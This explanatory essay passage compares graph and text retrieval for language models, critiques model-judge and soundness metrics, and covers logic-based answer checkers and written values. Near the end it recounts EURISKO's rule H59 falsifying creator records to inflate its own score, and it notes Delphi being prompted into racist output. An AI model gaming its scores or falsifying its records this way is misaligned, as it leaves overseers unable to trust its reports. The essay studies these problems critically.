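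Retrieving more evidence did not always produce better answers. On questions that required connecting several facts from a novel, the graph method HippoRAG, a predecessor of HippoRAG2, retrieved 88% of the necessary evidence, compared with 64% for text search, but its answers were less accurate (38.5% against 42.9%). The material it retrieved was also less relevant to the questions, by Xiang and colleagues' measure. Irrelevant material from the same novel is probably harder to ignore than the unrelated triples that did no harm in Canedo's experiment.

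### What the graph costs

GraphRAG's local search gave the model 9,770 tokens per question on MultiHop-RAG, while text search gave it 3,631. Han and colleagues therefore reran text search with about as many tokens as the graph method, this time using the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

| | Overall | One answer inferred from several reports | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search, 3,631 tokens | 65.8% | 94.9% | 25.7% |
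| Text search, matched length | 71.0% | 96.0% | 43.7% |
| GraphRAG, local | 71.2% | 92.0% | 49.1% |

The graph's overall lead fell from 5.4 points to 0.2. It kept an advantage on questions about the order of events but did worse on those where the model had to infer one answer from several reports. A graph extracted by GPT-4o, a stronger and more expensive model than GPT-4o-mini, reached 75.1%, so a good enough graph may still be worth having. But retrieving more text is worth trying first, since that requires changing only one setting.

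Preparing the text index for MultiHop-RAG took a little over two minutes, while building GraphRAG's graph took about 93. The number of tokens used to answer a question varies even more between methods. For questions about the novels, Xiang and colleagues report an average of 879 tokens for text search, 1,008 for HippoRAG2 and 331,375 for GraphRAG's global search. HippoRAG2's prompts are short, but it uses many tokens in other steps. On LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, Han and colleagues found that HippoRAG2 used 17.4 million tokens in total and scored 0.525, compared with 4.9 million and 0.511 for text search.

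### Agents that search repeatedly

A model that can search more than once might not need a graph. For the question about the laureate, it could search for the winner, read that it was Fosse, and then search for Fosse's birthplace, a query that would match the biography well. A model that decides what to look up next is called a search agent. In *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?*, Fan, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested whether search agents remove the advantage of graphs.

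They connected several agents to one text search method and five graph methods. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, averaged over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue from the published scores. A response counted as correct if it contained the reference answer.

| | Text search | Best graph method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 25.2% | 52.4% | 27.2 points |
| Agent that searches when it needs information | 25.3% | 46.9% | 21.6 points |
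| Agent that splits the question into parts | 33.0% | 64.6% | 31.6 points |
| Agents trained to search | 27.9% | 53.5% | 25.6 points |

With repeated search, the gap between text and graph retrieval shrank for one of the two untrained agents and grew for the other. Their average gap was 26.6 points, almost the same as with a single search, although Fan and colleagues conclude that repeated search narrows the gap. On questions that need only one fact, text and graph retrieval were usually within a few points of each other, with or without an agent.

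These gaps are far larger than the three points in Han and colleagues' test, and the text baseline looks suspiciously weak. With one search, it scored 19% on HotpotQA. In Liu and Wei's tests, 56% of GPT-4o-mini's responses contained the right answer after a text search, and an old Llama model with 13 billion parameters scored 24% without searching. The models and question samples differ, but retrieval should not leave a model with a lower score than that. Fan and colleagues' text search covered all of Wikipedia as of 2018, so any graph built from a smaller collection would have been easier to search. But that can't be the whole explanation, because in a separate check on HotpotQA, one agent found relevant documents about equally often with text search and with HippoRAG2 (79% and 80%), yet its accuracy was about nine percentage points higher with HippoRAG2.

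The comparison also favours graphs because it uses the best of five graph methods for each question set but only one text search method. The largest model tested, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, is far weaker than the models that now run search agents. Moving from 7 to 32 billion parameters reduced the gap on HotpotQA from 9.0 points to 6.2 but increased it on MuSiQue from 19.8 to 23.4, so the gap for a current model is hard to predict. A builder whose agent already searches text well has little reason to add a graph before testing one on their own questions.

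### Judges that prefer longer answers

Many questions, such as what a collection of textbooks contains about soil, have no single right answer, so researchers often score responses by asking a model which of two is better. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (*How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, 2025) checked this method by comparing a graph system called LightRAG with itself. An unbiased judge should have rated the two sets of answers about equally, but GPT-4o-mini preferred one set 90% of the time.

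The winning answers were longer, and the judge always saw them first. Either property alone makes an answer more likely to win. With answers of about 200 tokens, an extra 25 tokens was enough to produce a gap of more than 50 points between the win rates. Results also changed when the researchers repeated the same comparison, so either system could win a single run.

Zeng and colleagues compared three graph systems with text search on textbooks. They showed each pair of answers in both orders, allowed ties, adjusted the shorter answer to match the length of the longer one, and ran everything 25 times. The LightRAG paper had reported that its system beat text search on 66.7% of questions about agriculture. With these corrections, LightRAG won on 39.1% and text search won on more. The best graph system still beat text search, but its win rate was on average less than 8 percentage points higher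 across three collections. Graph systems generally did better as the collection grew, and their answers were still more comprehensive.

Earlier evaluations had also used poor questions. A model generated them from the opening and closing passages of each document, and those for a Harry Potter novel included how to predict box office success. Zeng and colleagues generated new questions from a knowledge graph and the passages behind it. If this favours either side, it should favour the graph systems, so the finding that their remaining lead is small is more convincing. The length adjustment is harder to defend, because brevity sometimes makes an answer better.

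The order of the answers also affects stronger judges, but less so. Han and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which of two meeting summaries was more comprehensive. It chose the one from GraphRAG's local search 97% of the time in one order and 12% in the other. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 44% and 12%.

Giving the judge a reference answer helps, but the score still depends on which model is the judge. Liu and Wei had three models mark the same NexusRAG answers to medical questions, and the resulting accuracies were 63%, 74% and 79%. All three judges ranked NexusRAG above LinearRAG, so comparisons within one study can be sound even when its percentages are not comparable with those of another.

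### Accuracy is not a hallucination rate

Most of these results are accuracy scores, which reward guessing, so a system can score higher and still hallucinate more.

MultiHop-RAG includes some questions that the documents cannot answer, for which the correct response is that there is not enough information. These questions are the closest thing to a direct test of hallucination in Han and colleagues' study. The 8-billion-parameter Llama responded correctly to 96% of them with text search, 86% with HippoRAG2, 80% with GraphRAG's local search and 19% with its global search. The two graph methods with higher overall accuracy than text search were thus more likely than text search to produce an answer when none existed. Retrieving triples alone gave the highest score, 98.7%, but a model that receives very little information will often decline to answer anyway.

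Better retrieval had the same side effect. For the larger Llama, replacing GPT-4o-mini's graph with GPT-4o's raised overall accuracy by about four points but lowered the score on unanswerable questions from 88.7% to 81.1%. Giving text search more tokens lowered that score from 91.4% to 88.7%. A prompt full of related material seems to make a model more likely to answer, even when the material doesn't contain the answer.

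Xiang and colleagues measured faithfulness only on creative tasks, such as retelling a scene as a newspaper article. All seven graph methods scored higher than text search on the novels, where HippoRAG scored 71.5% and text search 49.2%, and five of the seven did on the medical guidelines. But the measure checks an answer against the material the system retrieved, so a system that retrieves more text has more that could support its answer, and an answer based on an irrelevant passage can still count as faithful.

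Sui and colleagues counted the false claims in ordinary answers in their test with DBpedia, but none of the five comparisons did. Reviews of the field have the same difficulty. Wagner, Kitzelmann and Boersch (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination by Integrating Knowledge Graphs into LLM Inference*, searched several academic libraries for methods intended to reduce hallucination and closely analyzed nine publications. They conclude that knowledge graphs can significantly improve performance on benchmark datasets, but this improvement doesn't establish that the models made fewer false statements. Dolci and colleagues add that researchers often test these methods on questions the graph is assumed to be able to answer, whereas users of a general chatbot ask about anything.

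Reporting the shares of right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately would be fairer. It would take very little extra work, because researchers already have the answers and only need to sort them differently.

### Cleaning the graph, and who does it

Extracted graphs contain many duplicates. Zheng and colleagues show one in which "LLMs", "Large Language Models" and the Spanish "modelos de lenguaje grandes" are separate entries. To clean such graphs, they used a program to merge similar entries until 40% of them were gone, then had a model score each triple for reliability and remove the worst.

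A model judge compared answers from four graph systems on four collections of documents, before and after the graph was cleaned. The cleaned graph won between 50% and 58% of the overall comparisons. Judging from the percentages, each collection probably had about 250 questions, so only three of the 16 results would stand out from chance on their own. Still, none fell below 50%, so a small benefit is likely. At the very least, the graph could shrink by 40% without making the answers worse. On two collections, merging as many as 70% of the entries did no visible harm.

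Merging duplicates mattered more than removing unreliable triples. This may mean that false triples are rare or that the models don't use them, but the judge might also have missed their effect. It rated answers for qualities such as comprehensiveness and diversity without reference answers, so a fluent answer built on a false triple could easily win.

No person reviewed any of these triples, and none of the comparisons isolates the value of human curation. That would require testing the same system with two graphs that have the same coverage and format, only one of which people had corrected. Studies that use Wikidata or PrimeKG don't isolate the value of curation either, because they have no uncorrected version of the same graph.

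The closest evidence on whether a better graph improves answers comes from Han and colleagues, who changed the extraction model and kept the rest of the system fixed. GPT-4o's graph helped the larger Llama, but the smaller one had an accuracy of 68.7% with it and 69.0% with GPT-4o-mini's graph. Better triples evidently help only if the model can use them. The medical guidelines in Xiang and colleagues' benchmark would suit a direct test. Doctors could correct the extracted graph, and researchers could then ask the same questions with both versions and count wrong answers and refusals separately.

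## Tests of checking answers with logic and proof

A model that receives the right facts in its prompt can still misstate them, so some developers check the answer after the model writes it. In 1995 Lenat suggested using Cyc to check the output of speech recognizers, and in 2023 he and Marcus suggested using it to check the output of language models. Researchers have since tested checkers with far smaller sets of rules than Cyc, usually one organization's policy. The weak point of these checkers is the translation from English into logic.

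### Cyc as a partner for language models

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe five ways to combine Cyc with a language model. Cyc could help reject false statements, with each system used to challenge the other's output. It could derive billions of true statements too obvious for anyone to write down, such as that people believe cats can breathe, and developers would then train models on them. It could also draw further conclusions from a conversation, and support an answer with a chain of reasons and their sources. Finally, the model could translate English sentences into new assertions for Cyc.

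They tried that last idea on one sentence. They gave GPT-3 an English question, whether "you" had touched a blue object in the French capital on a certain date, and asked for it in CycL. The answer included these lines:

```
(isa ?object BlueObject)
(isa ?date Date)
(touched ?object ?date)
```

The Cyc team was amazed at first because GPT-3's translation looked nearly right. But it has a date touching the object, and it leaves out "you". Lenat and Marcus thought it might still be easier for Cyc to repair such a draft than to translate the English from scratch.

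The closest thing to a trial in the paper is a project with the Cleveland Clinic, in which Cyc searched for a causal chain that could explain each statistical link between a mutation and a disease. One chain led in about ten steps from a mutation to early osteoporosis. It also predicted slightly raised vitamin D levels, which the team could look for in the patient records. The project did not use a language model, and the paper gives no success rate.

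In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus (2023) recalls that he and Lenat knew this paper would probably be Lenat's last. No published test of Cyc with a language model seems to have followed, and in 2025 Tudor and colleagues still described the pairing as "purely an idea for the future". They favour s(CASP), an open-source reasoner, and describe chatbots in which a language model turns the user's words into logical statements and s(CASP) reasons from them. So pairing a language model with a logical reasoner is workable, but nobody has shown what Cyc's 30 million assertions would add.

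### How a solver checks an answer

Suppose a company's travel policy allows staff to claim a hotel night if the meeting is more than 100 km from their office and they have a receipt, and not otherwise. A model drafts formal rules from the policy, and someone in the travel department approves them:

```
1.  distance > 100 and hasReceipt  →  canClaim
2.  distance ≤ 100                 →  not canClaim
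3.  not hasReceipt                 →  not canClaim
```

An employee writes to the company's chatbot, "My meeting is 150 km away and I have a receipt. Can I claim the hotel?" The chatbot says yes. The check then runs as follows:

1. A model translates the exchange into premises (distance = 150, hasReceipt) and a conclusion (canClaim), using only terms from the approved rules.
2. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, looks for a case in which the rules and premises hold but the conclusion is false.
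3. It also looks for a case in which they hold and the conclusion is true.
4. If it finds only true cases, the answer is valid. If it finds only false ones, the answer is invalid. If it finds both, the answer is undecided.

In each row below, the chatbot has answered yes.

| What the employee wrote | Premises after translation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 150 km away, "I have a receipt" | distance = 150, hasReceipt | Valid |
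| 80 km away, "I have a receipt" | distance = 80, hasReceipt | Invalid |
| 150 km away, nothing about a receipt | distance = 150 | Undecided |
| 150 km away, "all I have is the booking confirmation" | distance = 150, not hasReceipt | Invalid |
| The same message, mistranslated | distance = 150, hasReceipt | Valid |

An undecided verdict is useful because the solver can return both cases it found, one with a receipt and one without, and the chatbot can then ask about the receipt.

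In the last row, the translating model treated a booking confirmation as a receipt, so a wrong answer passed. The solver made no mistake, since the conclusion follows from the premises it was given. But the employee now has a false answer that the company's system marked as verified, citing rule 1. In the Halo exam, people translated every question by hand and a committee checked their work, whereas a chatbot has to translate each message automatically.

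### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells a check of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, to companies that run chatbots. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, reported that its soundness exceeds 99%. A fuller account by An, Bayless and colleagues, under the same title, gives the counts behind that claim.

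The service first splits a policy document into passages, and a model translates each passage into variables and rules. A program then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing and warns of contradictory rules. The service uses templates to put the rules into simple English, so that no model can distort them. The customer can then read the rules and try them on test questions. One document of 274 short pages produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables, so reviewing a long policy thoroughly takes a lot of work.

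When the chatbot answers a question, three models translate the exchange separately. A solver compares what the translations imply, so different wording does not count as disagreement. By default, the service judges a claim only if all three models support it. Otherwise, it reports that the translation is ambiguous. In the hotel example, this would catch the error if one of the models distinguished a booking confirmation from a receipt, but not if all three made the same mistake. The whole check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

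An and colleagues use an invented park to show what the logic can add. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee for the discount. Visitors can buy credits worth $1 for 60 cents each and use them for up to half of the fee, but doing so caps the discount at 25%. Tax adds 10%. A senior with $35.40 asks about visiting in the low season, and the chatbot answers that the money isn't enough.

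```
without credits:   $37.50 − 40% + $10          = $32.50    plus tax = $35.75
with credits:      $37.50 − 25% + $10          = $38.125
                   $15 of it paid in credits, which cost $9
                   $9 + $23.125 in cash        = $32.125   plus tax = $35.34
```

So the senior can get in with six cents to spare. Amazon's check was undecided and gave one case for each outcome. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, which were no longer the newest models when An and colleagues wrote, both accepted the chatbot's answer as correct.

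### What 99% soundness means

Amazon defines soundness as

```
1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all answers checked)
```

To measure it, An and colleagues used 377 correct answers to questions about policy documents and 186 faulty ones. They made most of the faulty answers by removing a condition, reversing a claim or merging contradictory conditions. The service checked each answer three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, using rules that nobody had reviewed. It approved 169 right answers and 10 wrong ones, which gives a soundness of 99.4%. Scaled to 1,000 answers, the results look like this:

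| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 100 | 6 | 106 |
| Not approved | 570 | 324 | 894 |
| Total | 670 | 330 | 1,000 |

Six of the 106 approved answers are wrong, so 94% of approved answers are right. The "99% soundness" figure measures something different, because it counts every answer that the service declines to approve as a success, even if that answer was right. A program that approved nothing would score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge this and also report that the service approved 14.9% of the right answers.

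The 894 answers without approval include those the service judged wrong, those it could not decide and those it could not translate reliably, but the published counts for this test do not separate them. Most of the 894 were right, and a company that blocked every unapproved answer would stop its chatbot from answering most of the time. Amazon holds that in banking or health care, false approvals do more harm than failing to approve correct answers, and that unapproved answers can go back to the model for revision or on to a person.

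How far a customer can trust an approval also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. A third of the answers in the test were wrong, which is more than a company would tolerate. If only 50 in 1,000 were wrong and the other rates stayed the same, the service would approve about 142 right answers and one wrong one. But An and colleagues warn that the errors they created for the test may not resemble the ones models really make. For instance, a model might mistake a booking confirmation for a receipt, which differs from removing a condition or reversing a claim.

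### Does the logic help?

The same test included language models that judged the answers directly, without any formal rules. When three judgements had to agree, the models approved 366 right answers and 30 wrong ones. That is three times as many wrong answers as Amazon's service approved, but also more than twice as many right ones.

| | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
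|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's check, three translations | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Amazon's check, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Three model judgements that must agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% |
| Logic-LM | 210 | 33 | 13.6% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 1.3% |

The gap between 5.6% and 7.6% could be due to chance, particularly since each answer appears three times. With a single translation, the service did no better than the judges. Much of its high soundness therefore comes from approving very little, and judges told to be equally strict might have matched it. The stronger argument for the rules is that a person can inspect and correct them. When the service rejects an answer, it lists the rules responsible, whereas a model's explanation of its verdict may be wrong.

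In *LINC*, an earlier system from 2023, a language model translates the premises and the conclusion into first-order logic, and a theorem prover does the deduction. LINC makes several translations and takes a vote on the prover's verdicts. Logic-LM, also from 2023, works similarly but lets the model correct its formulas. Both systems translate the background rules afresh for every question, so nobody can review the rules in advance, and the model has many more chances to fail. In Amazon's test, LINC could not produce a usable translation in 696 of the 1,689 cases, and Logic-LM could not in 1,149. *FoVer*, by Pei, Du and Jin, applies the same combination of translation and proof to a model's written reasoning.

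### Reviewing rules and revising answers

An and colleagues also had people review the rules that the service had extracted from the airline Ryanair's refund policy. On a test of 62 statements and questions, the service approved 11 right answers and two wrong ones with the unreviewed rules. After several hours of review, it approved 20 right answers and no wrong ones. The test is tiny, and the reviewers had seen about two thirds of it while they worked, but it is the best evidence here that human curation improves a checker.

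Some of the faults they found would be familiar to anyone who worked on Cyc. Near its beginning, the policy states that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. A later passage makes an exception for people who were denied boarding. The service had turned both into strict rules:

```
flightOperated and not travelled  →  not refundEligible
deniedBoarding                    →  refundEligible
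```

Together these imply that nobody can be denied boarding on a flight that operates. When someone asked about a passenger who had been denied boarding on such a flight, the service reported that the premises were impossible. Cyc would have treated the general rule as a default, but in this service a person had to add the exception.

Other faults were in the policy itself. Passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a five-hour delay, but the document doesn't make clear whether they still qualify if they took the flight. No translator could settle that, so the reviewers had to choose a reading. Asking the airline would be better, since a checker that enforces the wrong reading will keep rejecting correct answers.

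On human-reviewed policies from six businesses, three rounds of feedback and revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. Most of the gain came from undecided answers, which the model can often fix by adding the missing condition. In the hotel example, it could change "yes" to "yes, if you have a receipt". Answers with ambiguous translations were harder to fix, and only a quarter of them gained approval within five rounds.

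A model that keeps revising until an answer passes may find one that passes because of a mistranslation. On the original test questions, approvals rose from 10.5% to 23.6% over ten rounds. Based on the published rates, the three model judges would have rejected about two fifths of the answers approved at the end. Those judges often reject right answers too, so the true error rate is probably lower. On 14 questions that the documents do not answer, the service ended up approving one response, while the other methods approved between nine and 14.

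### Mistranslations that give the right verdict

A mistranslation can be hard to spot even for someone who knows what the solver should return. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a translator writes "less than" instead of "greater than". The solver can satisfy both versions, so it returns the same verdict for each. In the hotel example, a rule with its comparison reversed would still give the expected result for every question that didn't depend on distance.

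To find such errors, Singh and colleagues compared each translation with a reference version they took to be correct. A solver searched for a case that satisfied one but not the other. If no such case exists, the two are equivalent. Of the 950 model-written translations they collected, 260 gave the expected verdict but were not equivalent to the reference. They left out translations that failed in more obvious ways, so this share is not an error rate for ordinary use.

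A real product has no reference to compare a translation with, so they trained a language model to judge the translation from the original problem alone. Given a faithful translation and an unfaithful one, it scored the faithful one higher about 96% of the time. Checking whether five translations agreed reached 86%. On a smaller set, turning the logic back into English and comparing it with the original reached only 58%, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement between translations is a fairly good test, which supports Amazon's use of it, but it misses errors that the translations share.

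Lenat and Marcus suggested a way to get more references. A model could translate the English that Cyc generates from its assertions back into CycL, and comparing the result with the original assertion would reveal any errors. This could produce millions of training examples without anyone writing new ones, though the model would be trained on Cyc's English rather than customers' English.

Singh and colleagues' method uses a second language model to approve the first one's translation. The proof remains exact, but the system as a whole can again be wrong some of the time, and a builder has to measure how often on real questions, as with any other model.

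### Checking claims against a graph

A checker can avoid translating a claim into a formal language by comparing it with triples. In *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization*, Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness (2026) compared ways of doing this on FactKG, a set of 108,675 true and false claims about the contents of DBpedia. Each claim comes with the triples directly connected to the people or things it mentions, more than 50 on average.

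| Method | All claims | Claims with a negation |
|---|---|---|
| 29 hand-designed features and a classifier | 66.5% | 41.1% |
| QA-GNN, passing information along the graph's links | 69.6% | 50.6% |
| BERT, reading the triples as text | 92.7% | 91.7% |

Upadhyay and colleagues call the first method symbolic, but it doesn't use logic. Its features are measurements of the graph, such as how many triples it contains and how many of the claim's entities appear in it. The most useful feature was the number of disconnected pieces. A classifier given only such measurements can't distinguish "was born in Haugesund" from "was not born in Haugesund", so its poor score isn't evidence of how well an inference engine would do. The comparison between QA-GNN and BERT is more informative. QA-GNN received the same triples as BERT and did much worse, probably because BERT could compare the words of the claim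 directly with the words of each triple.

They also gave 300 of the claims to two small OpenAI models, first without the triples and then with them. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 84.3%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 74.7% to 84.0%. Even with the triples, both models scored below BERT, but BERT had been trained on some 86,000 FactKG claims, while the OpenAI models were given ten worked examples. The 300 claims also included a larger share of difficult types. Newer models might do considerably better.

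With the triples, GPT-4.1-mini correctly rejected 94% of the false claims but accepted only 70% of the true ones. A product that deleted every claim such a checker rejected would lose nearly a third of the model's true statements. Some of the true claims may have depended on facts missing from the triples. On claims that required a chain of facts, GPT-4.1-mini scored 73% with or without the triples, and those chains often include facts not directly connected to the subject. FactKG has only two verdicts, true and false. A checker that could also answer "undecided", as Amazon's can, would avoid treating a gap in the graph as a refutation.

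All the answers with triples cited the ones they relied on, about six each. Upadhyay and colleagues did not check whether the cited triples supported the verdicts. That would be worth doing before showing users the citations, which they are likely to take as proof.

### Why it works in mathematics

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that they certified it the next day. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann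 Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, reports computer checks that confirmed both this proof and a later 76,000-line version.

Mathlib is a library of definitions and theorems in Lean, which volunteers write and review. Much like Cyc, it is a hand-curated knowledge base, and it has had the success that Cyc's founders wanted. People can build on its contents without knowing who wrote them, because Lean has checked every theorem. Unlike the full Cyc, anyone can download it for free. Chaudhri and colleagues name Lean as one possible language for a new general knowledge resource, with parts that engineers could install as easily as a software library.

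Lean makes an unreliable author much less of a problem. A language model can try thousands of faulty arguments, and the checker will reject each one at the step where it fails. Nobody has to read 17 million lines to trust the result. They do need to be sure that the last line expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib contains a statement of it, which amounts to this:

```
for every complex number s other than 1:
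if  zeta(s) = 0  and  s is not −2, −4, −6, ...
then  the real part of s is 1/2
```

A number theorist can compare this with the textbook version in a few minutes, and then check the definition of zeta. Translation can go wrong in mathematics too. For example, Mathlib defines 1/0 as 0 because every function in Lean must return a value for every input, so a carelessly written statement can be provable for reasons its author didn't intend. But thousands of experts can examine the single statement about zeta, and once they have approved it, it doesn't need to be checked again. Amazon's service has to translate every customer exchange, and normally nobody looks at the result. An and colleagues point out that researchers who translate mathematics can also usually assume that people have already formalized the underlying theory.

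Mathematicians share a definition of a prime number that settles every case, but most everyday words have no such definition. One finance department may accept a card statement as a receipt and another may not, and neither is misusing the word. A company can adopt a definition for its own staff, but it will still meet cases it didn't foresee. For example, the reviewers of Ryanair's policy found that it covered a death before the day of travel but not one on the day itself.

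A theorem states every condition its conclusion depends on. If the author forgets one, the proof fails and the author finds out. Everyday conclusions depend on more conditions than anyone could list, so Cyc relies on defaults. Lenat and Marcus give the example of a person who sees their daughter take her first step. From six general rules, including that people love their children and that they smile when something makes them happy, an inference engine can conclude that the person is smiling. Every step is logically correct, but the person might be crying instead. Lenat and Marcus therefore call the result an argument rather than a proof. A checker that used such rules to reject a model's answers would sometimes reject correct ones.

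Designers can still make some everyday questions more like mathematical ones. The travel department could add a checkbox labeled "I have a receipt issued by the hotel" to the claim form, with a separate field for the distance. The solver would then get its premises directly from the employee, and no model would have to decide what counts as a receipt.

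## Evidence on written values and value drift

A company can write down its travel policy and have a solver apply it to each answer a chatbot gives. It is harder to tell whether written norms keep a system's values steady through training or over a long task. The oldest evidence comes from a program Lenat wrote before he started Cyc.

### The rule that took credit

EURISKO was a discovery program whose stalling helped persuade Lenat to enter knowledge by hand. It stored both concepts and rules of thumb as entries with named slots. A slot called Worth held a number from 0 to 1,000, and other things being equal, rules with a higher Worth took priority. In a war game about fleets of spaceships, the Worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 after simulated battles showed that enough armour made a ship immune to them. Another slot held the name of each entry's creator. The journalist George Johnson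 reports that at first every entry listed Lenat as its creator, but later more and more listed the rule that had produced them.

Rules were entries too, so a rule could change other rules. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes H59, one of the first rules the program wrote. H59 soon had nearly the highest possible Worth, and Lenat's team could not see why. They watched it and found that whenever a new conjecture earned a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

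This was hard to prevent, because any safeguard would itself be code, and EURISKO's rules had full access to the code. The team eventually set aside a small amount of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

Writing values down explicitly therefore does not keep them in force if the system can also edit them. H59 falsified the record that EURISKO used to calculate Worth, apparently without changing the calculation itself, so protecting the calculation alone would not have been enough. Similarly, an expenses agent that cannot edit the travel policy can still get around it if it can falsely confirm that it has a receipt.

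Another of EURISKO's rules was that all machine-written rules were terrible and should be deleted. By luck, EURISKO chose that rule as one of the first to delete. During the war game, Lenat went through the results each morning, after about 12 hours of running, and deleted rules he thought invalid and rewarded the ones he liked, so whatever stability EURISKO had came partly from his review.

These are anecdotes about one program, and Lenat gives no count of how often such rules arose. They also give one reason to favour explicit rules over a trained network, which has no entry like H59 to look at. Once the team looked at H59, they could work out what it did and trace its high score to a single action.

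### Delphi and its bank of judgments

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model that gives moral verdicts on everyday situations. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the paper that introduced it, Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments. Crowd workers had made these judgments for four earlier datasets, and the Norm Bank includes them unchanged.

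*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, gives examples of how Delphi responds to context. Delphi labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On situations held back from training, it matched the crowd workers' labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 and 60.2% for GPT-3.

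That comparison favors Delphi, which had trained on judgments from the same sources in the same format. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% when its prompt included some examples, so much of its deficit came from having no examples of the kind of answer the test required. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the Norm Bank's examples, fewer than 2,000 judgments, and training on the rest added about six points. Most of Delphi's ability probably came from the underlying model, which had already been trained to answer commonsense questions.

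The figure also measures agreement with a particular group. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the judges were educated white Americans and that Delphi had little awareness of other cultures. They say they do not endorse the judgments as correct.

Users could easily get bad judgments from Delphi outside its test set. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi called spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children reasonable, $15,000 okay, $15 million also okay, and $15 billion wasteful. The order is sensible, but few people would set the limit that high. Visitors also got Delphi to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements fairly easily, and its website had a disclaimer within days.

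The Norm Bank's contents were also open to criticism. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points to two of Delphi's verdicts, that drinking soy milk is bad if you are allergic to soy and that you shouldn't drink coffee if you are Mormon. The first is medical advice and the second is a religious rule, yet Delphi states both in the same form as a verdict on theft. Jiang and colleagues reply that moral psychologists have found no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions. Even if that is so, it doesn't help someone who needs to know whose norm Delphi is applying. In Cyc, the rule about coffee could have gone into a microtheory for Mormon belief.

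Jiang and colleagues took their method from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that people's underlying morality could be found by collecting their verdicts on many cases. Rawls later added that general principles of justice must be able to correct those verdicts, since a whole crowd can share a prejudice. Delphi alone uses only the collected verdicts. The journal version therefore adds two studies of hybrid systems, which combine the learned model with top-down constraints, and presents them as a demonstration of what such systems could do.

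In Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, Jiang's team say that Delphi struggles with unlawful acts, and that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. A constraint could settle that case. But the team find running a red light in an emergency harder to judge, so whoever writes the constraint has to decide how to handle that exception, much as Cyc's staff did with birds that can't fly.

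Delphi does not retrieve anything from the Norm Bank when it produces a judgment, so the Norm Bank does not ground its outputs. Delphi's accuracy is also weak evidence about value drift, because its weights change only if someone retrains it. Until then, it will keep reproducing the judgments of the people who labelled its data, however much public opinion changes.

### How a written principle gets into a model

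Developers of current models usually start from a document rather than a collection of verdicts. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own a model specification. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes these documents as mixtures of objectives, prohibitions, ways to resolve conflicts, and character traits such as honesty and curiosity.

In Constitutional AI, a training method from 2022, a principle such as "Do not tell an employer about an employee's diagnosis" would enter the model roughly like this:

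1. The model answers a request, for instance from a manager who wants to know why someone is on leave.
2. A program shows the model its answer and the principle, and asks it to criticise the answer.
3. The model rewrites the answer to remove the fault.
4. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answer.
5. In a later stage, a model compares pairs of answers in the light of the principles, and training rewards whatever produced the better one.

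After many thousands of such rounds, the model tends to protect diagnoses without being shown the principle. People can still read and revise the document, which is one of the method's attractions, but they can't confirm that the weights encode the principle accurately.

A norm written for an inference engine works differently. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) gives this example:

```
O(agent_A, pay_fee)  IF  enters_park
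```

In a formal rule, O stands for an obligation. Once somebody records that agent A has entered the park, the engine always derives the obligation to pay, but somebody still has to decide what counts as entering. If the norm is instead the sentence "Visitors pay on entering the park", a language model determines whether a jogger who cuts across one corner has entered and whether to do anything about it, and its answers may be different tomorrow. However, the model will probably account for the fact that nobody meant to charge a paramedic, while the engine will apply the rule to the paramedic unless the rule has an exception.

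*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares constitutional principles to laws and notes that even people struggle to interpret such rules consistently. Ranking the rules solves only part of this problem. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), every rule has an explicit priority and the agent follows the highest-priority rule that applies, but it still has to judge which rules apply.

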